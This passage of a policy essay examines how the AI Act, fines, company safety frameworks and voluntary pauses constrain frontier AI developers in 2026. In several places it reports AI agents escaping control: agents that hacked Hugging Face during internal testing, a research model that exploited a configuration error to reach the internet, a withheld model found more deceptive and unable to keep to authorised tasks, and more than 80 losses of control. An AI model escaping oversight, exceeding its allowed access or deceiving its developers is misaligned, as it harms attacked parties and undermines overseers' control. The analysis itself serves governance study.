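The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, must detect breaches that mostly happen on companies' own computers. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Regulators are probably most likely to discover a skipped safety test when an employee reports it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a confidential channel for such reports, as well as one for the public and one for businesses that build products on someone else's model. These channels are cheap, but someone has to follow up the tips. The evaluation unit has 36 staff, far fewer than the 160 that the research group Pour Demain recommends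 for supervising these models by 2030.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it got its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which researchers, campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to go further and, if necessary, to impose fines and remove models from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build up the capacity to check those declarations.

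Neither the Commission nor California had announced a fine under its new AI law by early December 2026. Four months of enforcement is too short to conclude much about the AI Act. The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". In its first case under the Digital Services Act, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. At that speed, the first fine on a model developer under the AI Act would come in the second half of 2028.

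### Why an order may weigh more than a fine

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to fix a problem and, in serious cases, to restrict a model or take it off the market. A company with annual revenue of $68 billion takes in $186 million a day. If half of that comes from one model, losing the model for 22 days would cost the company as much revenue as the maximum fine. In June, American officials kept Fable 5 off the market for almost that long, nearly three weeks.

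Let L be the profit a company would lose through an order. It then complies when

p × (F + L) ≥ G

If losing the model for two months would cost the company in the example $3 billion in profit, the necessary p falls from 25% to about 10%. L is hard to estimate. Some customers would switch to the company's older models, which would reduce the loss, but others might move to a rival and never return.

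An order also prevents a company from simply paying a fine and continuing as before. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. Within weeks, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let users keep their data out of training and added an age check. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) attributes these changes to the ban rather than to the fine imposed more than a year and a half later. The same article describes two Irish cases in which the companies paid no fine. Meta postponed training its models on Europeans' public posts for almost a year after pressure from the Irish regulator, and X agreed to permanently stop using such posts to train Grok after the regulator went to court.

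These are selected successes, and in each the company wanted to stay in the European market. Still, they show that a regulator can, within weeks or months, change a product used by millions, whereas fines on the same companies have taken years.

The drawback of ordering a developer to withdraw a popular model is that hospitals and small businesses that did nothing wrong lose it too. The developer knows that officials will hesitate to do this. A threat that nobody expects the Commission to carry out adds little to p × L, however large L is. A threat to restrict one dangerous function or suspend new sign-ups would be less severe but more believable.

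### What AI companies have actually paid

Most fines on AI companies so far come from privacy law, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

| Company | Authority | Fine | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Italy | €15 million (2024) | Annulled in March 2026 |
| Character.AI | Italy | €158,000 (2026) | Announced in July |
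| Clearview AI | France | €20 million (2022) and €5.2 million (2023) | Second fine punished failure to obey the order behind the first |
| Clearview AI | Italy | €20 million (2022) | No reported payment |
| Clearview AI | Greece | €20 million (2022) | No reported payment |
| Clearview AI | Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024) | No reported payment |
| Clearview AI | United Kingdom | £7.5 million (2022) | Before the Court of Appeal |

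The Garante fined OpenAI for violations that included training ChatGPT on personal data without establishing a legal basis and failing to report a data breach. A court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the whole sum, and annulled it a year later without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should have handed the case to the Irish regulator once that regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's European base, in February 2024. The Garante had opened its formal case less than three weeks earlier and reached its decision in November 2024.

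According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the lawyers Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga think the ruling may leave no regulator able to punish what OpenAI did before it had a European base. They also point out that another foreign company could launch first and choose its regulator later. When they wrote in June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court. The AI Act closes this gap for general-purpose models, because the Commission enforces the rules itself wherever the developer is based.

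The Italian regulator has continued to fine smaller companies. In 2025 it fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. In July 2026 it fined Character.AI, whose users, including minors, chat with invented characters, €158,000. Radiocor's *AI* reports that the regulator found weaknesses in the company's age checks and its protection of children. The fine is probably less than the cost of building a good age check, so the pressure to improve must come mostly from the investigation and any orders.

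Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet so that police forces and other customers could identify people by their faces. Four EU countries have fined it a total of €95.7 million. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* describes how, in 2021, the French regulator ordered the company to delete its data on people in France, then fined it in 2022 and again in 2023 for not doing so. Carter's *Dutch Regulator Fines Clearview AI £25.6M Over “Illegal Database”* reports the Dutch fine, which was larger but had no more visible effect.

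Clearview has no office or bank account in Europe for a regulator to seize. URM Consulting's *ICO's Appeal in Clearview AI Case Upheld* describes fines on companies without local assets as practically unenforceable in Britain too. In Becker's terms, p is close to zero because the fine is unlikely to be collected, even though everybody knows about the breach.

The British case is still undecided more than four years after the fine. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because it thought British privacy law did not apply to Clearview. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 but later let the company appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025)). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 19 October 2026 (Crane (2026), *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal*), and no judgment had appeared by early December. Clearview argues that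 an order to delete its data could end its business (Burt (2026), *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The company has reason to exaggerate in court, but it plausibly fears the order more than a fine it may never pay.

American courts have had more effect on Clearview because they can enforce their rulings against it. In 2022 it settled a case in Illinois by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private businesses in the United States. Private lawsuits have also cost AI companies far more than regulators have. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries, a hundred times the fine that OpenAI avoided.

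### Announced fines and collected fines

Fines are also hard to collect outside AI. PPC Land counts €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, about €2.8 billion of which has been annulled or is being contested. The largest annulled fine was €746 million against Amazon, which a Luxembourg court annulled in March 2026. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed whether the company was at fault and whether the fine was proportionate.

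The privacy group noyb, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, says that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has announced against large companies. That figure will probably rise, because fines under appeal may still be paid. But a company that expects to keep the money for most of a decade faces a much smaller expected penalty than the announced fine.

PPC Land also reports that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. If that were the chance of punishment in the skipped-test example, the fine would have to be $38 billion to deter the company, more than half its yearly revenue. This comparison overstates the problem, because most privacy cases are small complaints that nobody would expect to end in a fine, and a regulator would look much harder at a leading AI developer. Still, when the law caps fines at 3% of turnover, they can't make up for a very low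 chance of punishment.

### Measured effects in other fields

The clearest evidence that fines change corporate behaviour comes from pollution. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) compared how often American pulp and paper mills in the 1990s broke their water-pollution limits before and after regulators in the same state issued a fine. In the year after an additional fine, the state's violation rate fell by about two-thirds. Almost all of this fall came from mills reacting to the regulator's new reputation, including mills that had not been fined. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

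That is a large effect for modest fines, but the mills had to measure their own discharges and report them regularly, so violations were easy to see. No comparable measurement exists for a safety test that a developer skipped. The fines were also not assigned at random. A state may impose a fine when it is becoming stricter in other ways, in which case the estimated effect of the fine includes the effects of those other changes.

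Esther Duflo and colleagues (2018) worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of factories. Those factories complied only slightly more than the others. Because the extra inspections were assigned at random, they found few of the extreme polluters, which were the ones the regulator punished. The researchers estimated that inspections reduced pollution three times as much when the regulator chose the factories as when the same number were assigned at random. This suggests that a small office such as the Commission's would achieve little through more inspections alone, and that its staff should concentrate on the developers most likely to be breaking the rules.

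Evidence on privacy fines is weaker. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 websites when the GDPR took effect in May 2018. In the first weeks, the average site shared visitors' data with 15% fewer outside technology companies, but the number returned to its earlier level by the end of the year. Regulators had imposed no large fine by then. The threat of fines of up to 4% of turnover seems to have worked briefly, until companies noticed that there was little enforcement. The researchers could not rule out that the whole market was growing for other reasons.

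A fine combined with an order can change a company's behaviour. At the end of 2021, the French regulator fined Google €150 million for making it harder to refuse tracking cookies than to accept them. It gave Google three months to fix this and threatened a further €100,000 for each day of delay. The following spring, Google introduced a button to refuse all cookies. The daily amount was tiny for Google, so the order or the prospect of a second large fine probably mattered more.

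A fall in share price can add to the penalty. Adrian Ford and colleagues (2023) found that companies' share prices fell by about 1% on average, relative to the market, in the days after a GDPR fine. For a company worth $500 billion, that would be $5 billion, more than twice the maximum fine in the worked example. Share prices measure what investors expect, not whether the company handles personal data better afterwards. A small average fall over a few days could also easily be due to other news.

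The broadest review, by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016), combined dozens of studies of corporate crime and found that punishment alone had no consistent effect. The best results came from programmes that used several measures together, such as regular inspections, advice to companies and penalties for those that still refused to comply. CSIS found that American export officials were cutting back on training, among other things, while they raised penalties.

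### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can also increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at these centres rose over the following weeks and settled at about twice its earlier level. It hardly changed at the four centres without a fine. When the six centres dropped the fine, parents continued to come late.

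The researchers suggest that parents had previously felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting. The fine turned the teacher's time into a service with a low price. A company can likewise treat a small fine as a price. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, has complained that too many businesses saw export controls as "a cost of doing business", according to the law firm Torres Trade Law. The fine of $20,000 a day in the federal bill on data-centre reporting would encourage the same attitude among operators of the largest sites.

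The comparison between parents and companies has limits. Ten shekels was far less than an extra quarter of an hour was worth to most parents, and the study did not test a large fine. Companies also have less guilt for a fine to remove than parents do, though their engineers may feel a lot of it. The lesson for the American state laws is that a $1 million fine could do harm if managers began to treat it as the official price of skipping a test. Raising the fine for each repeat violation, as New York does, makes it less like a price, but $3 million is still low.

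### Fines that deter too much

Companies reply that heavy penalties discourage useful work, particularly when a duty is vague. The AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and two competent engineers may disagree about whether a developer has done enough. Let q be the chance that a regulator wrongly fines a company that did comply. The company then complies only when

(p − q) × F ≥ G

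Unclear rules weaken a fine's deterrent effect and also burden companies that comply. If the fine is $2.04 billion and the company in the example has a 25% chance of being fined when it skips the test (p) and a 5% chance when it complies (q), skipping the test raises its expected fine by $408 million. That is no longer enough reason to run the test. The company also faces an expected fine of $102 million even if it does everything right, which might lead it to delay a harmless product or keep it out of Europe.

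The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act reduces q, because a developer that follows it has a good idea of what the Commission expects. The Commission's habit of talking to companies first also reduces q, but it reduces p too.

Heavy fines can also encourage companies to hide their mistakes. Suppose a developer's agent has escaped from a test, and the developer believes that staying silent carries a 25% chance of a $2.04 billion fine. It will report the incident only if the fine for reporting is below $510 million. A regulator can encourage reporting by fining companies much less if they come forward, and American prosecutors already offer leniency to companies that disclose their own export violations. There is a good case for not fining developers that promptly report unintended incidents, since the information is worth more than the fine.

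### Harms no company could pay for

The most serious objection to fines is that they can fail to deter a company from risking a disaster that would do more damage than the company is worth. Suppose a safety measure costs $500 million and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The measure prevents $1 billion of expected damage, so the company ought to take it. But if the company is worth $100 billion, that is the most its owners can lose. Their expected loss from the accident is only $100 million, so on financial grounds alone they will skip the measure, even if they are certain that a court would hold the company liable. Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

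A settlement has already, on a small scale, given victims a financial interest in the success of the company they accused. When Clearview settled a group of American privacy lawsuits in 2025, it could not afford a suitable payment, so it gave some of the people whose faces it had collected a claim on 23% of the company, worth about $52 million.

One remedy is to fine companies for skipping a safety measure, as the AI Act does, instead of waiting for an accident. The fine needed to deter a breach then no longer depends on the size of the possible disaster, and the maximum of $2.04 billion is enough as long as the Commission would notice at least a quarter of such breaches. In 2024 Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, so that a company pays for the risk it took while it still has the money.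 Courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and the approach works only if smaller accidents come before a disaster.

Both remedies assume that the people in charge respond to money. A chief executive who believes that the first company to build a much more powerful system will dominate the industry may put G at hundreds of billions of dollars, far above any fine in current law. Only a measure that stops the training run or the release would then be strong enough.

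## Voluntary commitments and company pauses

A company can stop a training run or hold back a model without a government order. OpenAI did both in 2026. Most leading developers have published policies meant to specify when they should do this.

### How a company safety policy works

In a typical policy, the company describes a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises certain safeguards if a model has it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compares these policies. It lists, among other elements, a timetable for testing, a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready, and an intention to test models at their full ability. Testing at full ability matters because a test that misses a dangerous ability won't trigger the promised response.

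OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two danger levels, High and Critical. The company promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

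A group of senior OpenAI staff recommends which safeguards to require. The company's leadership can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI itself sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result.

### How well companies have kept their promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to make eight voluntary commitments. Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release and protecting their trained parameters from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each company independently, agreed on 76% of the scores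 and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect their models' parameters, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The study gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual scores average 17%.

These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company that guards its parameters well but doesn't say so gets zero. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they make no models that produce either. All 16 published their models' capabilities, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. The study is good evidence that outsiders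 were unable to confirm nearly half of what the companies had promised, but it can't show how many promises they broke or whether the White House changed what they did.

It is also hard to hold companies to their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

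The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The vague wording of the policies is a bigger problem. Most companies write that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and none scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. If a company promises to stop when a risk becomes "severe", nobody can easily prove that it broke the promise. Several companies also measure their risk against what competitors are doing, so they could all lower their standards together without breaking their own policies.

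In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, but outside experts did the grading. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 points), ahead of OpenAI with 2.28, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The best grade for safety policies was a B−. No company got more than a D+ for its preparations against existential risks, and six failed. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

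### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause of 2026 in August, a few weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face. It had also found early signs that a new model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer while the company experimented with smaller ones.

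OpenAI also began monitoring its research models much more closely. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, a considerable amount for a company short of chips. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, and it released the model soon afterwards with extra safeguards.

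The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. Monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). On 28 September, during this pause, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

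No regulator had ordered any of this, and it delayed OpenAI in a close race. But the August pause came too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened before OpenAI had classed any model as Critical. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it began. In September OpenAI's own monitors raised the alarm, so the new system was probably an improvement. The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and OpenAI continued some of its other work during the first.

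OpenAI's stated policy now goes further, requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument of the kind aviation and nuclear companies prepare, but OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

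### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The threshold applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 filing, a document for investors, that it had met this threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

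Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

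The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required protection against theft by state-backed hackers for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI research, and the company promised to pause training if its security fell short. A revision in February 2026 replaced that promise with regular public risk reports, some of which outsiders review. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. Meeting the threshold in November therefore required Anthropic to report on the risk, but not to pause training.

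Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met before it had to, since waiting for proof could mean acting too late. But such a declaration is much easier to make when it doesn't lead to a pause. METR reviewed the August risk report and thought it had understated the acceleration, which suggests that outside checks are useful even when the company controls what the public can read.

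### Who polices a company's own rules

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job.

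Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to protect details of its security, but an evaluator such as METR can't do its work unless employees speak openly. OpenAI also wrote the confidentiality rules, investigated the breach and chose the punishment. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, which could happen even if the dismissals were justified. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain managers, but it may not cover disclosures to METR, which is a private organisation.

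One remedy is to let outsiders work inside the company. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme that OpenAI announced in November gives staff from four research organisations much less. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who objected that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Assessors from one of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. For now,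 the arrangement would not help an employee who wants to report something without the company knowing.

A state can also go to court over a company's public promises. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other escapes, under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled people about how well it monitored its experiments. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators full details. No court has ruled on these allegations. If California wins, companies may keep their promises more carefully or make fewer of them.

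### Competition and antitrust law

A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman told employees in September that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers. The leading companies had already signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some of their work but not stopping. Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that had made OpenAI pause.

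American antitrust law makes a joint pause risky. Each company may slow down on its own, but an agreement between competitors to do so could illegally restrict supply, and customers who sue and win can collect three times their losses. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. Companies could more easily defend a shared testing standard that left each free to decide when to release its models.

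On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements are weak evidence of a secret deal, particularly since Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in November. But even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about safety talks.

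Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for such talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies exchange test results, but they would probably want firmer protection before agreeing to stop training. A law requiring the pause would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for both government measures and joint action by developers.

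### A model of the race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses game theory to work out when competition leads developers to cut corners. Two developers race to complete *W* steps and win a large prize, *B*. A safe developer takes precautions and works at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips them and works at a higher speed, *s*, but has a probability *r* of a disaster that destroys everything it has gained. The calculations below leave out the model's cost of precautions and income along the way, because in a short race these matter much less than the prize.

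Let V = B/W, the prize per step. Two safe developers share the prize and get V/2 each per round. Two unsafe developers finish sooner, so each gets sV/2 per round if it avoids a disaster. Both are better off being safe when

V/2 > (1 − r) × sV/2, or r > 1 − 1/s

But an unsafe developer that races against a safe one takes the whole prize. Developers in the model tend to copy whoever is doing best. Safe conduct spreads if it does better on average against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe:

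V/2 + 0 > (1 − r) × (sV + sV/2), or r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If *s* is 1.5, the two limits are 0.33 and 0.78. Between these limits, both developers would be better off being safe, but competition makes them unsafe. The table shows what each developer gets per round if V is 100.

| Chance of disaster (*r*) | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | What developers end up doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
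| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 120 | Skipping precautions, which benefits both |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | Skipping precautions, which hurts both |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Taking precautions |

Suppose a regulator punishes every unsafe developer by cutting its speed from 1.5 to 0.5. When the chance of disaster is 0.6, this helps, because developers take precautions and their expected benefit is 50 instead of 30. When the chance is 0.2, they also take precautions, but their expected benefit is 50 instead of 60, so the rule blocks useful work. The regulator could exempt low-risk projects if it knew the chance of disaster (*r*) and the speed of unsafe development (*s*), but it seldom knows either for a new technology.

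*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only developers that break a voluntary safety agreement. Before a race between two developers, each can offer to work safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. The other developer or a regulator punishes a developer that breaks the agreement, but not one that openly refuses to join. If one developer refuses, the one that wanted an agreement skips the precautions too, so refusing doesn't bring an easy win.

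When the chance of disaster is 0.6, developers each get a payoff of 50 with a deal and 30 without one, so they join. When it is 0.2, they get 50 with a deal and 60 without, so they stay out and continue the useful work. The regulator therefore does not have to estimate the risk, but it does have to punish developers that sign and then skip the precautions, because at 0.6 a developer that did this would otherwise get 60. In the simulations, some developers still cheated when punishing them slowed the punisher as much as the cheat.

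The model's main weakness is that it includes only the developers' gains and losses. In the low-risk case, each developer gains 10 by skipping precautions. If a disaster also made outsiders lose more than 50 for each developer, the outsiders' expected loss would exceed that gain (0.2 × 50 = 10), and staying out of the deal would no longer be harmless. Han and colleagues found the same pattern when the developers shared the losses from a disaster, but the public's losses from a serious AI accident could be far larger than any prize.

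Developers must also know their own risk. A developer that believed its chance of disaster was 0.2 when it was actually 0.6 would stay out of a deal it should join. In the model, developers correct such mistakes by copying more successful competitors over many races, but this doesn't help if the first disaster is catastrophic.

Somebody also has to notice a broken promise before anyone can punish it, and the disputes over OpenAI's staff and assessors show how hard that is from outside the company. A company has no lawful way to slow down a rival that cheats, so a court or regulator would have to punish it. Finally, the version with promises has only two developers. With five or six, one that refused to join might keep the rest racing.

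### What happened in older industries

The main trade association of the American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The programme required every member to adopt a set of safety and environmental codes, but in its early years it had no independent inspections and no effective penalty for members that ignored the codes.

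Using government records of toxic emissions, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, were reducing their emissions more slowly than other chemical companies. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Some companies may have joined for the reputation and relied on it instead of cleaning up.

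The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents, which fell by about 69% at members' plants. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on neighbours. If that is right, AI developers should be fairly good at keeping promises that protect their own business, such as securing their model parameters against theft, and worse at keeping those that mainly protect people outside the company.

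American nuclear operators built a stronger system after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They set up an institute whose experts inspect and rate every plant, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premiums. Joseph Rees (1994), who studied the institute, thought it also owed much of its authority to the government regulator, which could step in if a plant ignored the institute's advice. AI companies have nothing comparable yet, though the assessors at OpenAI could develop into something similar.

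### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes a legal duty to reduce systemic risks but leaves most of the detail open. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in that detail. A developer that signs its safety chapter must write a safety framework, state in advance which risks it will accept, and send the framework to the Commission's AI Office. It must also report serious incidents within fixed periods, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

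A developer can refuse to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Meta did, or sign only the safety chapter, as xAI did. In Han and colleagues' model, a developer that refuses to commit cannot be punished. Under the EU's AI Act it still can be, and it must show in some other way that it complies. This prevents a careless developer from escaping its duties by refusing to commit, but it gives up the main advantage of Han and colleagues' model and may burden some harmless projects. The Act's compute threshold limits that burden by excluding smaller AI models.

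California's SB 53 relies more heavily than the EU's code on the company's own safety plan, and Stelling and colleagues note that the legal definition of a breach is unclear. The law could encourage companies to write vaguer plans, because a statement that a company "may consider" a pause is hard to violate. The EU's code reduces this problem by specifying what a company's safety framework must contain.

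OpenAI now keeps both a Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law, and a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the EU's code and California's law. The latter mainly covers released models. OpenAI applies it to models in internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, so the EU's ability to prevent another one depends partly on how broadly the AI Office reads that exception.

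## Direct evidence on whether rules reduce AI harms

Very few researchers have checked whether harm from AI fell after a rule took effect. Most figures measure steps that come before any reduction in harm, such as Glasswing's count of patched flaws or the number of data centres that filed a report. The closest studies cover a hiring law in New York City, a short ban on ChatGPT in Italy and an American law against sexual deepfakes.

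### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm involving AI and merges those about the same event into one entry. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), it recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. That 55% rise does not show that AI became more dangerous or that new rules failed, because the count depends on three things:

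recorded incidents = use of AI × harm per use × share of harms reported

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommend using methods from epidemiology to separate changes in harm per use from changes in use and reporting. Suppose use doubled between 2024 and 2025. Harm per use would have fallen by 22% if the share of harms reported stayed the same, but risen by 55% if that share halved.

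Nobody knows whether the share of incidents that gets reported is rising or falling. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that a bias in the other direction is stronger, because journalists lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), such databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A rule that made small firms in Brazil much safer might therefore not change the number of recorded incidents.

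Entries also vary widely in how many harmful conversations they represent. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged American users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that these entries represented two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, because some of the later entries describe large groups of users. The measured harm therefore grew sixfold when counted in entries, but at least five-thousandfold when counted in estimated conversations.

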